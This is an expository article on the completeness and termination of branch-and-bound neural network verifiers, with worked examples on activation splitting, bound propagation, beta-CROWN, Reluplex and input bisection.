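# Completeness, termination and anytime bounds of branch-and-bound neural network verifiers

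## The verification problem, branch-and-bound, and what "complete" means

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network meets a stated requirement on every input from some region. Such a region usually contains infinitely many inputs, so testing cannot cover it all. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, studied 45 small networks that the field still uses as an example. The networks form a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five numbers describing the aircraft and a nearby intruder, and scores five possible advisories. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues wanted proofs, for instance that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain encounters with an intruder straight ahead.

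Many programs that look for such proofs use branch-and-bound. They cut the input region into parts, compute a lower bound on the network's output over each part, and cut again wherever the bound is too weak to give an answer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the entrants in the field's annual competition. The three that placed highest (α,β-CROWN, vibecheck and PyRAT) all include a search of this kind. Developers call many such tools "complete", meaning that with enough time the tool always reaches a correct yes or no. How far this is true depends on the network, the way of splitting, the arithmetic, the time limit, and which of the literature's several definitions of "complete" is used.

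### Verification as the sign of a minimum

Let f be a network with a single numerical output, and let C be a bounded region of inputs, typically a box with lower and upper limits on each input. The specification is the claim that f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in C, and a counterexample is an input x in C with f(x) < 0. The specification holds exactly when the global minimum of f on C is at least 0, so deciding it means finding the sign of that minimum. The minimum is called the margin, and an instance whose margin is exactly 0 is a tie.

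*Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) states the problem in this form. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) instead requires the output to be strictly positive. The two conventions differ only when the minimum of f is exactly 0, which satisfies f ≥ 0 but not f > 0.

Bunel and colleagues show that most requirements can be expressed as a comparison of a single output with zero by adding a few layers to the end of the network. A linear inequality on the original outputs becomes a final layer that computes the left side minus the right side. An "or" between inequalities becomes a maximum, and an "and" becomes a minimum. Neither requires a new kind of unit, because max(u, v) = v + max(0, u − v) and min(u, v) = −max(−u, −v).

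The standard case is the robustness of a classifier. Suppose a network computes a score for each of several labels and gives label k the highest score on a photograph x*. The claim is that changing each pixel by up to r cannot alter the label, so C is the box of all images whose pixels lie within r of those of x*. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, append a layer that computes the score of k minus the score of each label, and the claim becomes that none of these differences is negative anywhere in C. For a single output, let f be the smallest difference over the labels other than k. Label k is excluded because its difference from itself is always 0, so including it would make f equal 0 throughout C for every robust photograph. In this form, an input on which another label ties with k still counts as safe.

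### Lower bounds on a network's output

The networks consist of linear layers with a simple nonlinear function between them, most often the ReLU, max(0, z). A ReLU is called active when its input is positive, so that it outputs the input unchanged, and inactive when its input is negative, so that it outputs 0. Finding the minimum of a ReLU network over C is hard only because some ReLUs change state within C. If none did, the network would be a single linear function on C, and finding its minimum would be a linear program. Linear programs minimise a linear function under linear inequalities, and fast algorithms exist for solving them.

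Interval arithmetic is the way to get a lower bound with the least computation. It starts with the range of each input and computes the range of each quantity, layer by layer, up to the output. The resulting bound can be loose, as a toy network from Bunel and colleagues shows. The network has two inputs, each between −2 and 2, and two ReLUs, a = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and b = max(0, −x₁ − x₂). The output is −a − b, and the task is to show that it stays above −5, which is the same as showing that f = 5 − a − b is positive. Since f equals 5 − |x₁ + x₂|, its true minimum is 1. Interval arithmetic finds that a and b each lie between 0 and 4 and concludes that f ≥ 5 − 4 − 4 = −3. This bound is valid but too loose to prove that f is positive, because interval arithmetic ignores the fact that a and b depend on the same sum and are never positive together.

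The triangle relaxation keeps more of this information. Take a ReLU with input z and output y, and suppose the computed bounds place z between l < 0 and u > 0, so that the ReLU is unstable: as far as the bounds show, it may be active or inactive. Its exact graph is a bent line. The smallest convex shape around that line is a triangle, with three sides:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Replacing every unstable ReLU with its triangle turns the whole problem into a linear program. In the toy network, l = −4 and u = 4, so a ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 4)/2 and b ≤ (−x₁ − x₂ + 4)/2. The sum a + b is then at most 4, so f ≥ 1, which is the exact minimum in this case. In larger networks, the bound is usually below the exact minimum.

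Solving many linear programs is slow, so many current verifiers use linear bound propagation instead. This method bounds each unstable ReLU with one straight line above and one below, then carries these bounds back through the layers to the input. Xu and colleagues report that on a graphics processor this can be ten to a hundred times faster than solving the linear program. All these methods allow combinations of values that the network cannot produce, so the minimum they compute may be too low but never too high. A bound of 0 or more therefore proves the specification, while a negative bound is inconclusive.

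### The branch-and-bound loop

If the lower bound is negative, the verifier splits the problem, because ranges shrink on smaller parts and the relaxations tighten. Bunel and colleagues describe a generic branch-and-bound loop that does not specify how to split or how to compute bounds. The loop keeps a list of unfinished subproblems with their lower bounds. It also tracks the incumbent, which is the smallest value of f found so far at an actual input, and the global lower bound. The global lower bound is the smallest lower bound among the leaves, which are the subproblems the search has not split. At the start, the list holds the original problem, the incumbent is +∞ and the global lower bound is −∞. Each pass runs as follows.

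1. Pick a subproblem and take it off the list.
2. Split it into parts that together cover it.
3. Bound the minimum of f on each part from both sides. Any input in the part gives an upper bound, by evaluation; a relaxation gives the lower bound.
4. If an upper bound improves on the incumbent, it becomes the new incumbent. Prune every subproblem whose lower bound exceeds the incumbent, because the minimum cannot lie there, and put the surviving parts on the list.
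5. Update the global lower bound to the smallest lower bound on the list.

The loop ends when the incumbent and the global lower bound differ by at most a small number ε. The true minimum always lies between the two. The lower bound holds because the leaves cover C, so every x in C belongs to some leaf, and f(x) is at least that leaf's bound. Xu and colleagues conclude that the procedure is sound whenever its bounding method is.

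Run on the toy network with interval arithmetic, halving one input at a time and evaluating f at the centre of each box, the search produces these numbers:

| Range of x₁ | Range of x₂ | Range of a | Range of b | Lower bound on f | f at the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to 2 | −2 to 2 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 | −3 | 5 |
| −2 to 0 | −2 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 4 | −1 | 4 |
| 0 to 2 | −2 to 2 | 0 to 4 | 0 to 2 | −1 | 4 |
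| −2 to 0 | −2 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 4 | 1 | 3 |
| −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

After three splits the global lower bound has climbed from −3 to 1, and the specification is proved. A search for the minimum itself has further to go. Its incumbent is 3 and its global lower bound is 1, so with ε = 0.1 it has to keep cutting towards the corners (2, 2) and (−2, −2) until some centre gives a value close to 1. (Evaluating f at a corner would have ended the search at once; the choice of test points matters.)

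A verifier needs only the sign of the minimum, so Bunel and colleagues save computation by starting the incumbent at 0 instead of +∞. The loop then stops with a counterexample as soon as some input gives f < 0, and reports that the specification holds when the list is empty. Their pseudocode keeps a part only if its lower bound is below the incumbent, so it discards parts whose bound is 0 or higher. This is correct for the property f ≥ 0, but their property is f > 0, and the loop would report it as proved even if the minimum were exactly 0.

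*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2025) gives a slightly different sign-only loop. It reports a violation only when an upper bound over an entire part is negative, which means every input in that part is a counterexample. Evaluating single inputs will often find the violation sooner.

The two usual ways to split are activation splitting, which fixes one ReLU as active in one part and inactive in the other, and input bisection, which halves the range of one input, as in the table. Bunel and colleagues show that several earlier verifiers, including the Reluplex procedure of Katz and colleagues, are special cases of the loop that use one of these splits. The choice of split has a large effect on speed and also affects what can be proved about whether the loop ends.

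### What "complete" can mean

Current papers tend to attribute completeness to the branch-and-bound loop. *Closing the Loop* (2026), on networks that act as controllers, gives the usual account that bound propagation alone leaves verification incomplete and that verifiers recover completeness by adding branch-and-bound. This is a fair summary of the practice, but it treats as one several properties that can hold separately.

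A verifier is sound if it never answers "holds" when the specification is false. It is complete if, given unlimited time and memory, it gives a correct yes or no on every instance after finitely many steps. Below, "complete" has this meaning unless qualified.

Convergence is weaker. A method is convergent if its bounds approach the true minimum as splitting continues, even if they never reach it. When the margin is not 0, convergence is enough to settle the sign, because eventually either the global lower bound rises above 0 or the incumbent falls below it. On a tie, where the margin is 0, convergence may not be enough. Lower bounds of −1, −1/2, −1/4 and so on converge to 0 without reaching it, so a verifier that stops only when a lower bound reaches 0 will never terminate.

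A third property is completeness up to a tolerance, which is the usual meaning of "complete" in global optimisation. *Complete search for constrained global optimization*, by Neumaier, grades methods by rigour. A complete method can establish after a finite time that it has found an approximate global minimiser within prescribed tolerances, assuming exact calculation. A method that also controls all rounding errors is graded higher, as "rigorous". A convergent branch-and-bound method with valid bounds is complete in Neumaier's sense, because the gap between its bounds eventually drops below any ε > 0, but it need not be complete in the verifier's sense. If it stops at a gap of ε with the global lower bound still negative and the incumbent at 0 or above, it has established only that the margin lies between −ε and ε, which leaves the sign undetermined.

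In the competition that Ladner and colleagues report on, every instance has its own timeout, and a tool that runs out of time scores 0 points, the same as for answering "unknown". Whether a tool finishes within the limit depends on the tool, the machine and the instances. A tool with no completeness guarantee may therefore solve every instance in an easy benchmark, and one that is complete in principle can still leave half of another benchmark unsolved.

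Published definitions of completeness use different items from this collection. Bunel and colleagues sort algorithms into three classes. Unsound algorithms can prove only some false properties false, incomplete ones can prove only some true properties true, and complete ones "are able to report all correct properties". Their definition of completeness therefore includes soundness, but it does not mention time. Xu and colleagues say a complete verifier should give a definite yes or no "given sufficient time". This most naturally means that some finite time suffices for each instance, but the phrase is loose enough that a merely convergent method could seem to qualify. They add that such a verifier must solve the minimisation to a global minimum, which is more than a yes or no requires. They also warn that earlier work took completeness for granted, and that with activation splitting it can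 fail unless the verifier checks whether a combination of splits is possible.

Szász and colleagues call a verifier sound if the specification is true whenever the verifier answers "holds", and complete if it answers "holds" whenever the specification is true. These definitions don't require the verifier to produce a counterexample, or even to stop, when the specification is false. A program that answers "holds" on every true instance and runs forever on every false one would be both sound and complete, but a user could not tell from an unfinished run whether the instance was true or false.

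*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) uses much the same definition of "complete" in its introduction and a stricter one later. Under the stricter definition, a complete solver never returns "unknown" and is right whenever it returns "violated". Termination after finitely many steps is a separate requirement, needed because a solver that never returns anything would satisfy the other conditions.

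Katz and colleagues make a related distinction for Reluplex, which they present as a set of rules for deriving an answer. The rules are complete because some sequence of them always leads to an answer. Whether a program finds such a sequence depends on the order in which it applies the rules. Katz and colleagues describe an order that guarantees termination. In this report, a complete algorithm is one that produces a proof or a counterexample for any network in finite time. Of all these definitions, the one from Boetius and colleagues is closest to ours.

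### Completeness without soundness

Under the definition of Szász and colleagues, a program can be complete without proving anything. One such program searches C for a counterexample, by random sampling or by following gradients, and answers "holds" if it finds none. When the specification is true, no counterexample exists, so the program always answers "holds". Szász and colleagues point this out and therefore focus on soundness.

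A network with one input between 0 and 1 and the output f(x) = 1 − 2·max(0, 1 − 1,000,000·|x − 0.3|) shows the value of such an answer. Three ReLUs are enough to build it, two of them for the absolute value. The output is 1 almost everywhere but drops to −1 at x = 0.3, and it is negative only on an interval one millionth wide. A million random samples miss that interval with a probability of about 37%. Gradients do not help, because the function is flat except very close to the dip.

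SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, is a real program of this type. It samples the input region, refines the most promising points by numerical optimisation, and reports that the specification holds if the range of outputs it has found excludes a violation. Ladner and colleagues note that its developer, Sarthak Das, describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox sometimes answers "unknown", so it is not quite complete in the sense of Szász and colleagues. A program that prints "holds" for every instance without reading it is complete by their definition, and it also meets the stricter definition of Liu and colleagues and their termination requirement. Bunel and colleagues classify search methods as unsound, so a failed search never qualifies as complete in their scheme.

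A program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound but incomplete. SuperSimple, which Konstantin Kaulen entered in the same competition as a deliberately minimal baseline, is a useful tool that is also sound but incomplete. It searches for a counterexample, tries bound propagation once without splitting, and gives up if neither settles the question. Completeness is useful only if a verifier is also sound, so the definition used here requires a correct answer. The competition's scoring also discourages wrong answers. Ladner and colleagues list 10 points for a correct result and a penalty of 150 for an incorrect one, so a program that always printed "holds" would have a negative total score if more than one specification in sixteen were false and other tools exposed its errors with valid counterexamples.

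### NP-completeness limits speed, not decidability

Katz and colleagues show that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear constraints on inputs and outputs. Searching for a counterexample is one such problem. NP-complete problems are the hardest of the problems whose "yes" answers can be checked quickly using a short certificate, and a fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for all of them.

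The proof of hardness translates logical formulas into networks. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to a set of variables makes every clause in a list true, where each clause joins three variables (or their negations) with "or". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃) equals 1 when at least one of q₁, q₂ and q₃ is 1, and 0 otherwise. A network can compute this for each of n clauses and add the results, and the sum is n exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula. Further ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.

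Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired flaws in this proof. One was in how it treated inputs close but not equal to 0 or 1. Another was that Katz and colleagues used the counterexample itself as the certificate, without showing that some counterexample always has a short description. Sälzer and Lange instead use the pattern of active and inactive ReLUs as the certificate. Fixing this pattern leaves a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time.

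The repaired argument also shows that the problem is decidable. A network with n ReLUs has at most 2ⁿ patterns, so a program can solve one linear program for each in exact rational arithmetic and stop after finitely many steps with the right answer, ties included. This is consistent with NP-completeness, which means that no verifier can run in polynomial time on every instance unless P = NP.

Verification remains hard even for simple networks. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that it is coNP-hard with one hidden layer, one output and a single threshold on that output, which is nearly the smallest case of the canonical form. The class is coNP rather than NP because the question is whether all inputs comply, not whether one fails to. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) likewise classifies the question that complete verifiers answer as coNP-complete.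 *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that simple enumeration is essentially optimal in how its running time grows with the input dimension.

These are worst cases, and actual instances can be much easier. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and so up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, but Katz and colleagues often found that after splits on about a tenth of the ReLUs, the computed bounds fixed all the others. One property requires the "clear of conflict" score to stay below a threshold when the intruder is distant and slow. Reluplex proved it for 41 of the 45 networks, with about 1.5 million splits in total, and timed out on the other four.

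## Splitting activations: why the search is finite and when it decides

Activation splitting searches over ReLU patterns and can stop before enumerating them all. Each split adds a condition on the input z of one unstable ReLU, with z ≥ 0 in the active part and z < 0 in the inactive part. If N ReLUs are unstable on the whole of C, a path through the search tree can split at most N times, so the tree has at most 2^N leaves and the verifier makes at most 2^N − 1 splits. These limits hold for any order of subproblems and any choice of unstable ReLU, as long as the verifier never loosens a bound on a ReLU's input.

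A leaf is fully split if every ReLU on it has a fixed state. On such a leaf, the network is linear: f(x) = a·x + c for some fixed a and c. The inputs of the first-layer ReLUs are linear in x, and each of these ReLUs either always outputs its input on the leaf or always outputs 0, so the inputs of the second layer are also linear in x. The same argument applies to each later layer, up to the output. Every split condition is therefore a linear inequality in x.

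The verifier eventually runs out of ReLUs to split. Whether it has an answer by then depends on the bounds it computes on the fully split leaves.

### A search that ends without an answer

Xu and colleagues prove that branch-and-bound with ordinary bound propagation is incomplete under activation splitting. Their counterexample has one input x between −1 and 1 and two identical ReLUs:

f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x).

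The output is 0 everywhere, so the specification holds. Splitting both ReLUs gives four leaves.

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Inputs in the leaf | f on the leaf | Bound from propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | x ≥ 0 | x − x | 0 |
| inactive | inactive | x < 0 | 0 − 0 | 0 |
| inactive | active | none | 0 − x | −1 |
| active | inactive | none | x − 0 | −1 |

The last two leaves are empty, because no x is both negative and at least 0. Bound propagation does not detect this, because it uses a split only to replace the ReLU with a straight line, and then minimises the resulting linear function over all of C, including inputs that violate the split conditions. The global lower bound stays at −1, and no ReLU is left to split.

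The search would fail even if the example were not a tie. Adding 0.5 to f makes the margin 0.5, so the specification holds. The bounds on the four leaves become 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, and the verifier still cannot prove the specification.

Whether a real verifier gets stuck on this network depends on how it chooses slopes and which ReLU it splits first. Many verifiers optimize the slope of the line below an unstable ReLU, between 0 and 1. For the version with 0.5 added, slope 1/2 gives a bound of 0 on the whole region, so no split is needed. With 0.25 added instead, the best bound on the whole region is −0.25, so the verifier has to split, and a complete verifier has to succeed whichever ReLU it splits first. If it splits the subtracted ReLU first, the best slopes prove both parts without further splits. If it splits the other ReLU first, both parts get a bound of −0.75, and splitting again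 leads to the four leaves above, with −0.75 on the two empty ones.

### Solving a linear program on each undecided leaf

Xu and colleagues also give a remedy in their second theorem, which states that the search is complete if a linear program detects every empty leaf that the verifier cannot split further. To prove this, they divide the fully split leaves into empty and non-empty ones. The non-empty leaves alone cover C. They argue that bound propagation gives the exact minimum of f on each non-empty leaf, so the smallest of these bounds is the exact minimum over C.

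That last step needs a repair, because bound propagation ignores the split conditions on non-empty leaves too. Shifting the second ReLU and adding a constant gives a network that shows both problems:

f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5) + 0.1, with x between −1 and 1.

Its margin is 0.1.

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Inputs in the leaf | f on the leaf | Bound from propagation | Exact minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
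| active | active | 0.5 to 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| inactive | inactive | −1 to 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| active | inactive | 0 to 0.5 | x + 0.1 | −0.9 | 0.1 |
| inactive | active | none | 0.6 − x | −0.4 | none |

A feasibility check removes the last leaf but leaves the third one at −0.9. The linear program therefore has to minimise f over the leaf, not just test whether the leaf contains an input.

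With that change the theorem holds, and the proof is short. On every fully split leaf whose bound is still negative, let the verifier solve this linear program exactly: minimise a·x + c over all x in C that satisfy the split conditions, with each z < 0 relaxed to z ≤ 0. The relaxation is harmless. At z = 0 an active ReLU and an inactive one both output 0, so a·x + c still equals f(x) there. The program has three possible outcomes:

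- It has no solution. The leaf is empty, and the verifier discards it.
- Its minimum is 0 or more. No counterexample lies in the leaf, and the verifier discards it.
- Its minimum is negative. The input that attains it is a counterexample.

There are at most 2^N leaves, and solving each linear program takes finitely many steps. Every x in C lies in some leaf, so if the verifier discards all the leaves, f is at least 0 throughout C.

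A smallest leaf minimum of exactly 0 needs no special treatment, because an exact solver returns 0 and the verifier discards the leaf. The same holds for the original example of Xu and colleagues, where relaxing x < 0 to x ≤ 0 turns each "empty" leaf into the single point x = 0. The solver then returns a minimum of 0 instead of reporting that there is no solution, and the verifier discards the leaf either way. This assumes exact arithmetic, which commonly used solvers do not provide.

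The argument extends to max-pooling, which outputs the largest of several values. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, note that a verifier can convert max-pooling units into ReLU layers. As in the previous section, the maximum of two values takes one ReLU, so a window of four values takes three, one for each pair and one to compare the two results. This adds at most three to N for each window. Three ReLUs have eight patterns, more than the four needed to identify which value is largest, but the total number of patterns stays finite.

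*Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) points out that branch-and-bound yields complete verifiers only for piecewise-linear activations. A smooth function such as the sigmoid has no finite set of linear pieces to choose from.

### Calling the solver only when the search is stuck

Linear programs are slow to solve, so Xu and colleagues use bound propagation for as long as it makes progress. They describe two cases in which the verifier calls the linear programming solver: when further splitting no longer improves the bounds, and when it has split every unstable ReLU.

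In their pseudocode, the verifier instead starts solving linear programs when the list of open subproblems reaches a threshold η. Many subproblems on the list still contain unstable ReLUs, so the linear programs use the triangle relaxation together with the split conditions. If this settles a subproblem, the verifier tries its parent. Settling the parent removes everything below it, which can shrink the tree considerably. Xu and colleagues set η to 12,000 in their experiments because GPU memory was limited.

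They argue that this rule makes the algorithm complete, because the subproblems it sends to the solver include the worst case, in which every ReLU has been split. This argument can only hold for large trees. Their four-leaf example ends with two open leaves, far short of 12,000. More generally, a network with 13 or fewer unstable ReLUs produces a tree with at most 8,192 leaves, so it can never reach the threshold. For such networks, completeness depends on the condition in the text that the solver runs once no unstable ReLU remains, so an implementation that followed only the pseudocode would be incomplete.

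### Putting split conditions into the bound

*Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) includes the split conditions in bound propagation, which removes the need for a linear-programming solver. The method, β-CROWN, is part of the α,β-CROWN verifier.

The method gives each split ReLU a multiplier β_j ≥ 0. If the split made the ReLU active, so that z_j ≥ 0, the verifier subtracts β_j·z_j from the function it is minimising. If the split made it inactive, the verifier adds β_j·z_j. For any input in the leaf, each of these changes lowers the function or leaves it the same. This gives a valid bound:

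min of f over the leaf ≥ min over C of [ f(x) − Σ β_j·z_j(x) over active splits + Σ β_j·z_j(x) over inactive splits ].

The right-hand side is a minimum over the whole box C, which is easy to compute. On a fully split leaf the bracket is linear in x, so setting each input to one end of its range, depending on the sign of its coefficient, gives the minimum. If unstable ReLUs remain, the verifier bounds them with straight lines as before. Setting every multiplier to 0 gives ordinary bound propagation.

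Any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound, and the verifier uses gradient ascent to look for ones that give a better bound. Wang and colleagues prove that, for fixed bounds on the ReLU inputs, the best slopes and multipliers give exactly the value of the linear program. On one set of 100 image-classification properties, β-CROWN averaged 205 branches and the method of Xu and colleagues averaged 2,455, with the same basic rule for choosing which ReLUs to split.

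They also claim that branch-and-bound with β-CROWN and ReLU splits is "sound and complete". It is sound because every choice of multipliers gives a valid bound. Whether it is complete depends on what happens on the two difficult leaves of the shifted example.

On the non-empty leaf, f = x + 0.1 and the conditions are x ≥ 0 and x − 0.5 ≤ 0. Write β₁ and β₂ for the multipliers of the two ReLUs. The bound is the minimum of x + 0.1 − β₁x + β₂(x − 0.5) for x between −1 and 1, which is

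0.1 − 0.5β₂ − |1 − β₁ + β₂|.

With both multipliers at 0, this equals −0.9, as in the table. The best choice is β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 0, which gives 0.1, the exact minimum on the leaf.

On the empty leaf, f = 0.6 − x and the conditions are x ≤ 0 and x − 0.5 ≥ 0. The same calculation gives

0.6 + 0.5β₂ − |1 − β₁ + β₂|.

If β₁ = 1 + β₂, the last term vanishes and the bound is 0.6 + 0.5β₂, which grows without limit as β₂ increases.

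This pattern holds in general by linear-programming duality. On a non-empty fully split leaf, the best bound equals the exact minimum. On an empty fully split leaf, some choice of multipliers makes the added terms positive everywhere in C, and scaling those multipliers up raises the bound without limit. The verifier can discard the leaf as soon as the bound reaches 0.

### What gradient steps can guarantee

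A verifier takes only finitely many gradient steps on each leaf. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues used 20 steps of Adam, a standard gradient method. The learning rate for the multipliers started at 0.05 and shrank by 2% after each step. When the gradient is constant, as it is here until β₁ reaches 1, Adam moves a multiplier by the learning rate at every step.

Suppose the search reaches the two difficult leaves and starts both multipliers at 0. On the empty leaf, the bound reaches 0 after nine steps, when β₁ = 0.4. For the same to happen on the non-empty leaf, β₁ has to reach 0.9. After 20 steps, β₁ is about 0.83 and the bound is about −0.07, so the leaf is still undecided and needs three more steps, even though f is at least 0.1 on it.

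Extra steps do not always help. If the learning rate shrinks by 2% each time, the steps add up to at most 0.05/0.02 = 2.5, however many there are. Multiplying f by 10 does not change its sign anywhere, but β₁ would have to reach 4 on the empty leaf and 9 on the non-empty one. Both values exceed 2.5, so neither leaf would ever be settled.

In their completeness proof, Wang and colleagues observe that on a fully split leaf the bound is a concave function of the multipliers, so every local maximum is global. They propose a line search instead of a preset learning rate. The search chooses the length of each step by testing how the bound changes along the gradient, and they say that this guarantees convergence.

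A line search is not quite enough, because it can stall at kinks in the bound. On the empty leaf above, an exact line search starting from 0 moves to β₁ = 1, β₂ = 0, a kink where the bound is 0.6. Automatic differentiation normally takes the slope of |u| at u = 0 to be 0, so the gradient it returns there points along β₂ alone. Increasing β₂ alone lowers the bound, so the search stops at 0.6 even though the bound has no upper limit. Here 0.6 is enough to discard the leaf, but on another leaf the search could stall below 0. Standard results on gradient methods guarantee convergence if the step lengths instead shrink towards 0 while their sum grows without limit.

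Even guaranteed convergence does not settle every leaf:

- If the leaf is empty, or its exact minimum is positive, the bound reaches 0 after finitely many steps.
- If the exact minimum is 0, the bound may approach 0 from below without ever reaching it.
- If the exact minimum is negative, the bound stays negative, and the verifier needs a counterexample before it can answer.

The method as described has a gap in the last case. To look for counterexamples, both Wang and colleagues and Ferrari and colleagues evaluate f at the input that minimises the combined linear function over C. Ferrari and colleagues give the formula, which places each input at one end of its range, so the candidates are corners of C. The network in the previous section that dips below 0 only near x = 0.3 has the value 1 at both corners, x = 0 and x = 1, so this test would never find its counterexample, however well the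 multipliers converged. A linear-programming solver instead returns the minimising input within the leaf. Verifiers can also run a separate gradient-based search for counterexamples, but it is not guaranteed to find one.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge part of this in their appendix, noting that incomplete convergence can leave an empty leaf undetected, which makes the global lower bound weaker but still valid. They add that in most real runs the verifier finishes or times out before it has split every unstable ReLU. The loop in their pseudocode also stops when the incumbent and the global lower bound are within a tolerance δ of each other, or when the list of subproblems reaches a maximum length, and either exit can leave the property undecided.

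The completeness theorem is therefore correct for an idealised version of β-CROWN that maximises the bound exactly on every fully split leaf and recovers the minimising input. With 20 gradient steps, β-CROWN is sound but not guaranteed to be complete. The same applies to the verifier of Ferrari and colleagues, who cite Wang and colleagues for completeness. They add multipliers for constraints that link several ReLUs, which can reduce the number of splits. But every ReLU is already linear on a fully split leaf, so the optimisation must still converge there even with these constraints.

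### Why Reluplex terminates

From the start, Reluplex combines splitting with the simplex method, a classical algorithm for linear programs. It searches for a counterexample by keeping a tentative value for every quantity in the network and repairing the values that violate a constraint. Katz and colleagues represent each ReLU by two variables, its input and its output, which may temporarily disagree. Simplex first repairs any violated linear constraint. The procedure then picks a ReLU whose output does not match its input and changes one of the two. This may violate a linear constraint again, and the cycle repeats.

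Often no split is needed. In one worked example, Katz and colleagues ask whether a network with two ReLUs has an input between 0 and 1 that gives an output between 0.5 and 1. Their procedure repairs one ReLU, adjusts the other values to match, and finds such an input, 0.5.

Repairs alone might go on forever, because one repair can undo another. Katz and colleagues prevent this by counting the repairs to each ReLU and splitting on it once the count reaches a limit, which they set to 5 in their experiments. The simplex method terminates if it chooses variables by a rule that prevents cycling, such as Bland's rule. Each ReLU can be repaired only a limited number of times between splits, and a branch with n ReLUs can contain at most n splits, so every branch is finite and the tree is too.

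*Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which applies the procedure to convolutional networks, also states that some splits may be necessary to guarantee termination, but that in many cases the procedure does not need them.

Reluplex needs no separate feasibility check because the simplex method must satisfy the split conditions along with the other constraints. On an empty leaf, it reports that no solution exists. A counterexample to f ≥ 0 must satisfy the strict inequality f < 0, but the basic version of Reluplex handles only non-strict inequalities. If a user asks for f ≤ 0 instead, Reluplex reports a point where f = 0 as a violation. Katz and colleagues note that extensions of the simplex method can handle strict inequalities.

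### How many leaves can be non-empty

The bound of 2^N leaves is usually far too high when the network has few inputs. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which gives a bound of 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, but most of these activation patterns correspond to no input.

The count is easiest for a network with one hidden layer. Each ReLU switches state where its input is 0, which is a line if the network has two inputs and a hyperplane if it has more. The regions between these hyperplanes are the non-empty patterns. Three lines in a plane form at most seven regions, so at least one of the eight patterns is empty. In general, n hyperplanes divide a d-dimensional space into at most

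C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. With 300 ReLUs and 5 inputs, the sum is 19,918,128,986, or about 2 × 10¹⁰.

A verifier benefits from this only if it detects empty subproblems early. If it checks feasibility after every split and discards empty subproblems immediately, each remaining subproblem contains at least one region. Subproblems at the same depth do not share regions, so at most about 2 × 10¹⁰ subproblems remain at each level of the tree. With at most 300 levels of splits, the whole search needs no more than roughly 10¹³ checks. If the verifier delays these checks until every ReLU is fixed, it loses this guarantee, and only good bounds can keep the tree small. Planet, an earlier verifier that Bunel and colleagues describe, checks the feasibility of each partial assignment of ReLU states for this reason.

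Relaxing z < 0 to z ≤ 0 was harmless in the completeness proof, but here it can leave more patterns to search. If 300 ReLUs all switch at x = 0, that point satisfies all 2³⁰⁰ relaxed patterns, so a check that only tests whether a solution exists discards none of them. This requires an unusual coincidence among the weights. When the hyperplanes are in general position, relaxing the inequalities adds no patterns.

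The ACAS Xu networks have six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, so the one-layer formula has to be applied one layer at a time. Within a region where all earlier ReLUs are fixed, each of the next 50 ReLUs switches at a hyperplane in the 5-dimensional input space, and these hyperplanes cut the region into at most 2,369,936 pieces. Multiplying over six layers gives a limit of about 2 × 10³⁸ regions, which is far below 2³⁰⁰ but still much too large to enumerate.

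Actual searches were much smaller. For each property they settled, Katz and colleagues report the deepest nesting of splits, averaged over the networks tested. These averages ranged from 21 to 69. To prove that one network advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away, Reluplex made 548,496 splits in total, nested up to 50 deep. A full tree of depth 50 would have about 10¹⁵ leaves. Part of the reduction came from conflict analysis, which traces a contradiction back to the splits that caused it. If the fifth of eight nested splits is responsible, the procedure can undo the last three at once.

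The region count doesn't usefully limit the search for image classifiers, because it grows quickly with the number of inputs. The smallest network Xu and colleagues tested has 3,172 ReLUs and takes colour images with 3,072 input values. For a single layer of that size, practically all of the 2³¹⁷² patterns could be non-empty under the formula.

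## Splitting the input region: convergence in the limit

Activation splitting terminates because a network has finitely many ReLUs, but input bisection can continue indefinitely because a verifier can halve any box again. Its convergence guarantee relies on the error in the bounds shrinking as the boxes shrink. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, introduced an early verifier of this kind, ReluVal, which bounds the output with intervals and halves the range of one input whenever the bounds are inconclusive. On the ACAS Xu networks, ReluVal was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex. It took less than four hours on one property for which Reluplex had timed out after more than five days. They also prove that the method converges, though this result needs careful interpretation.

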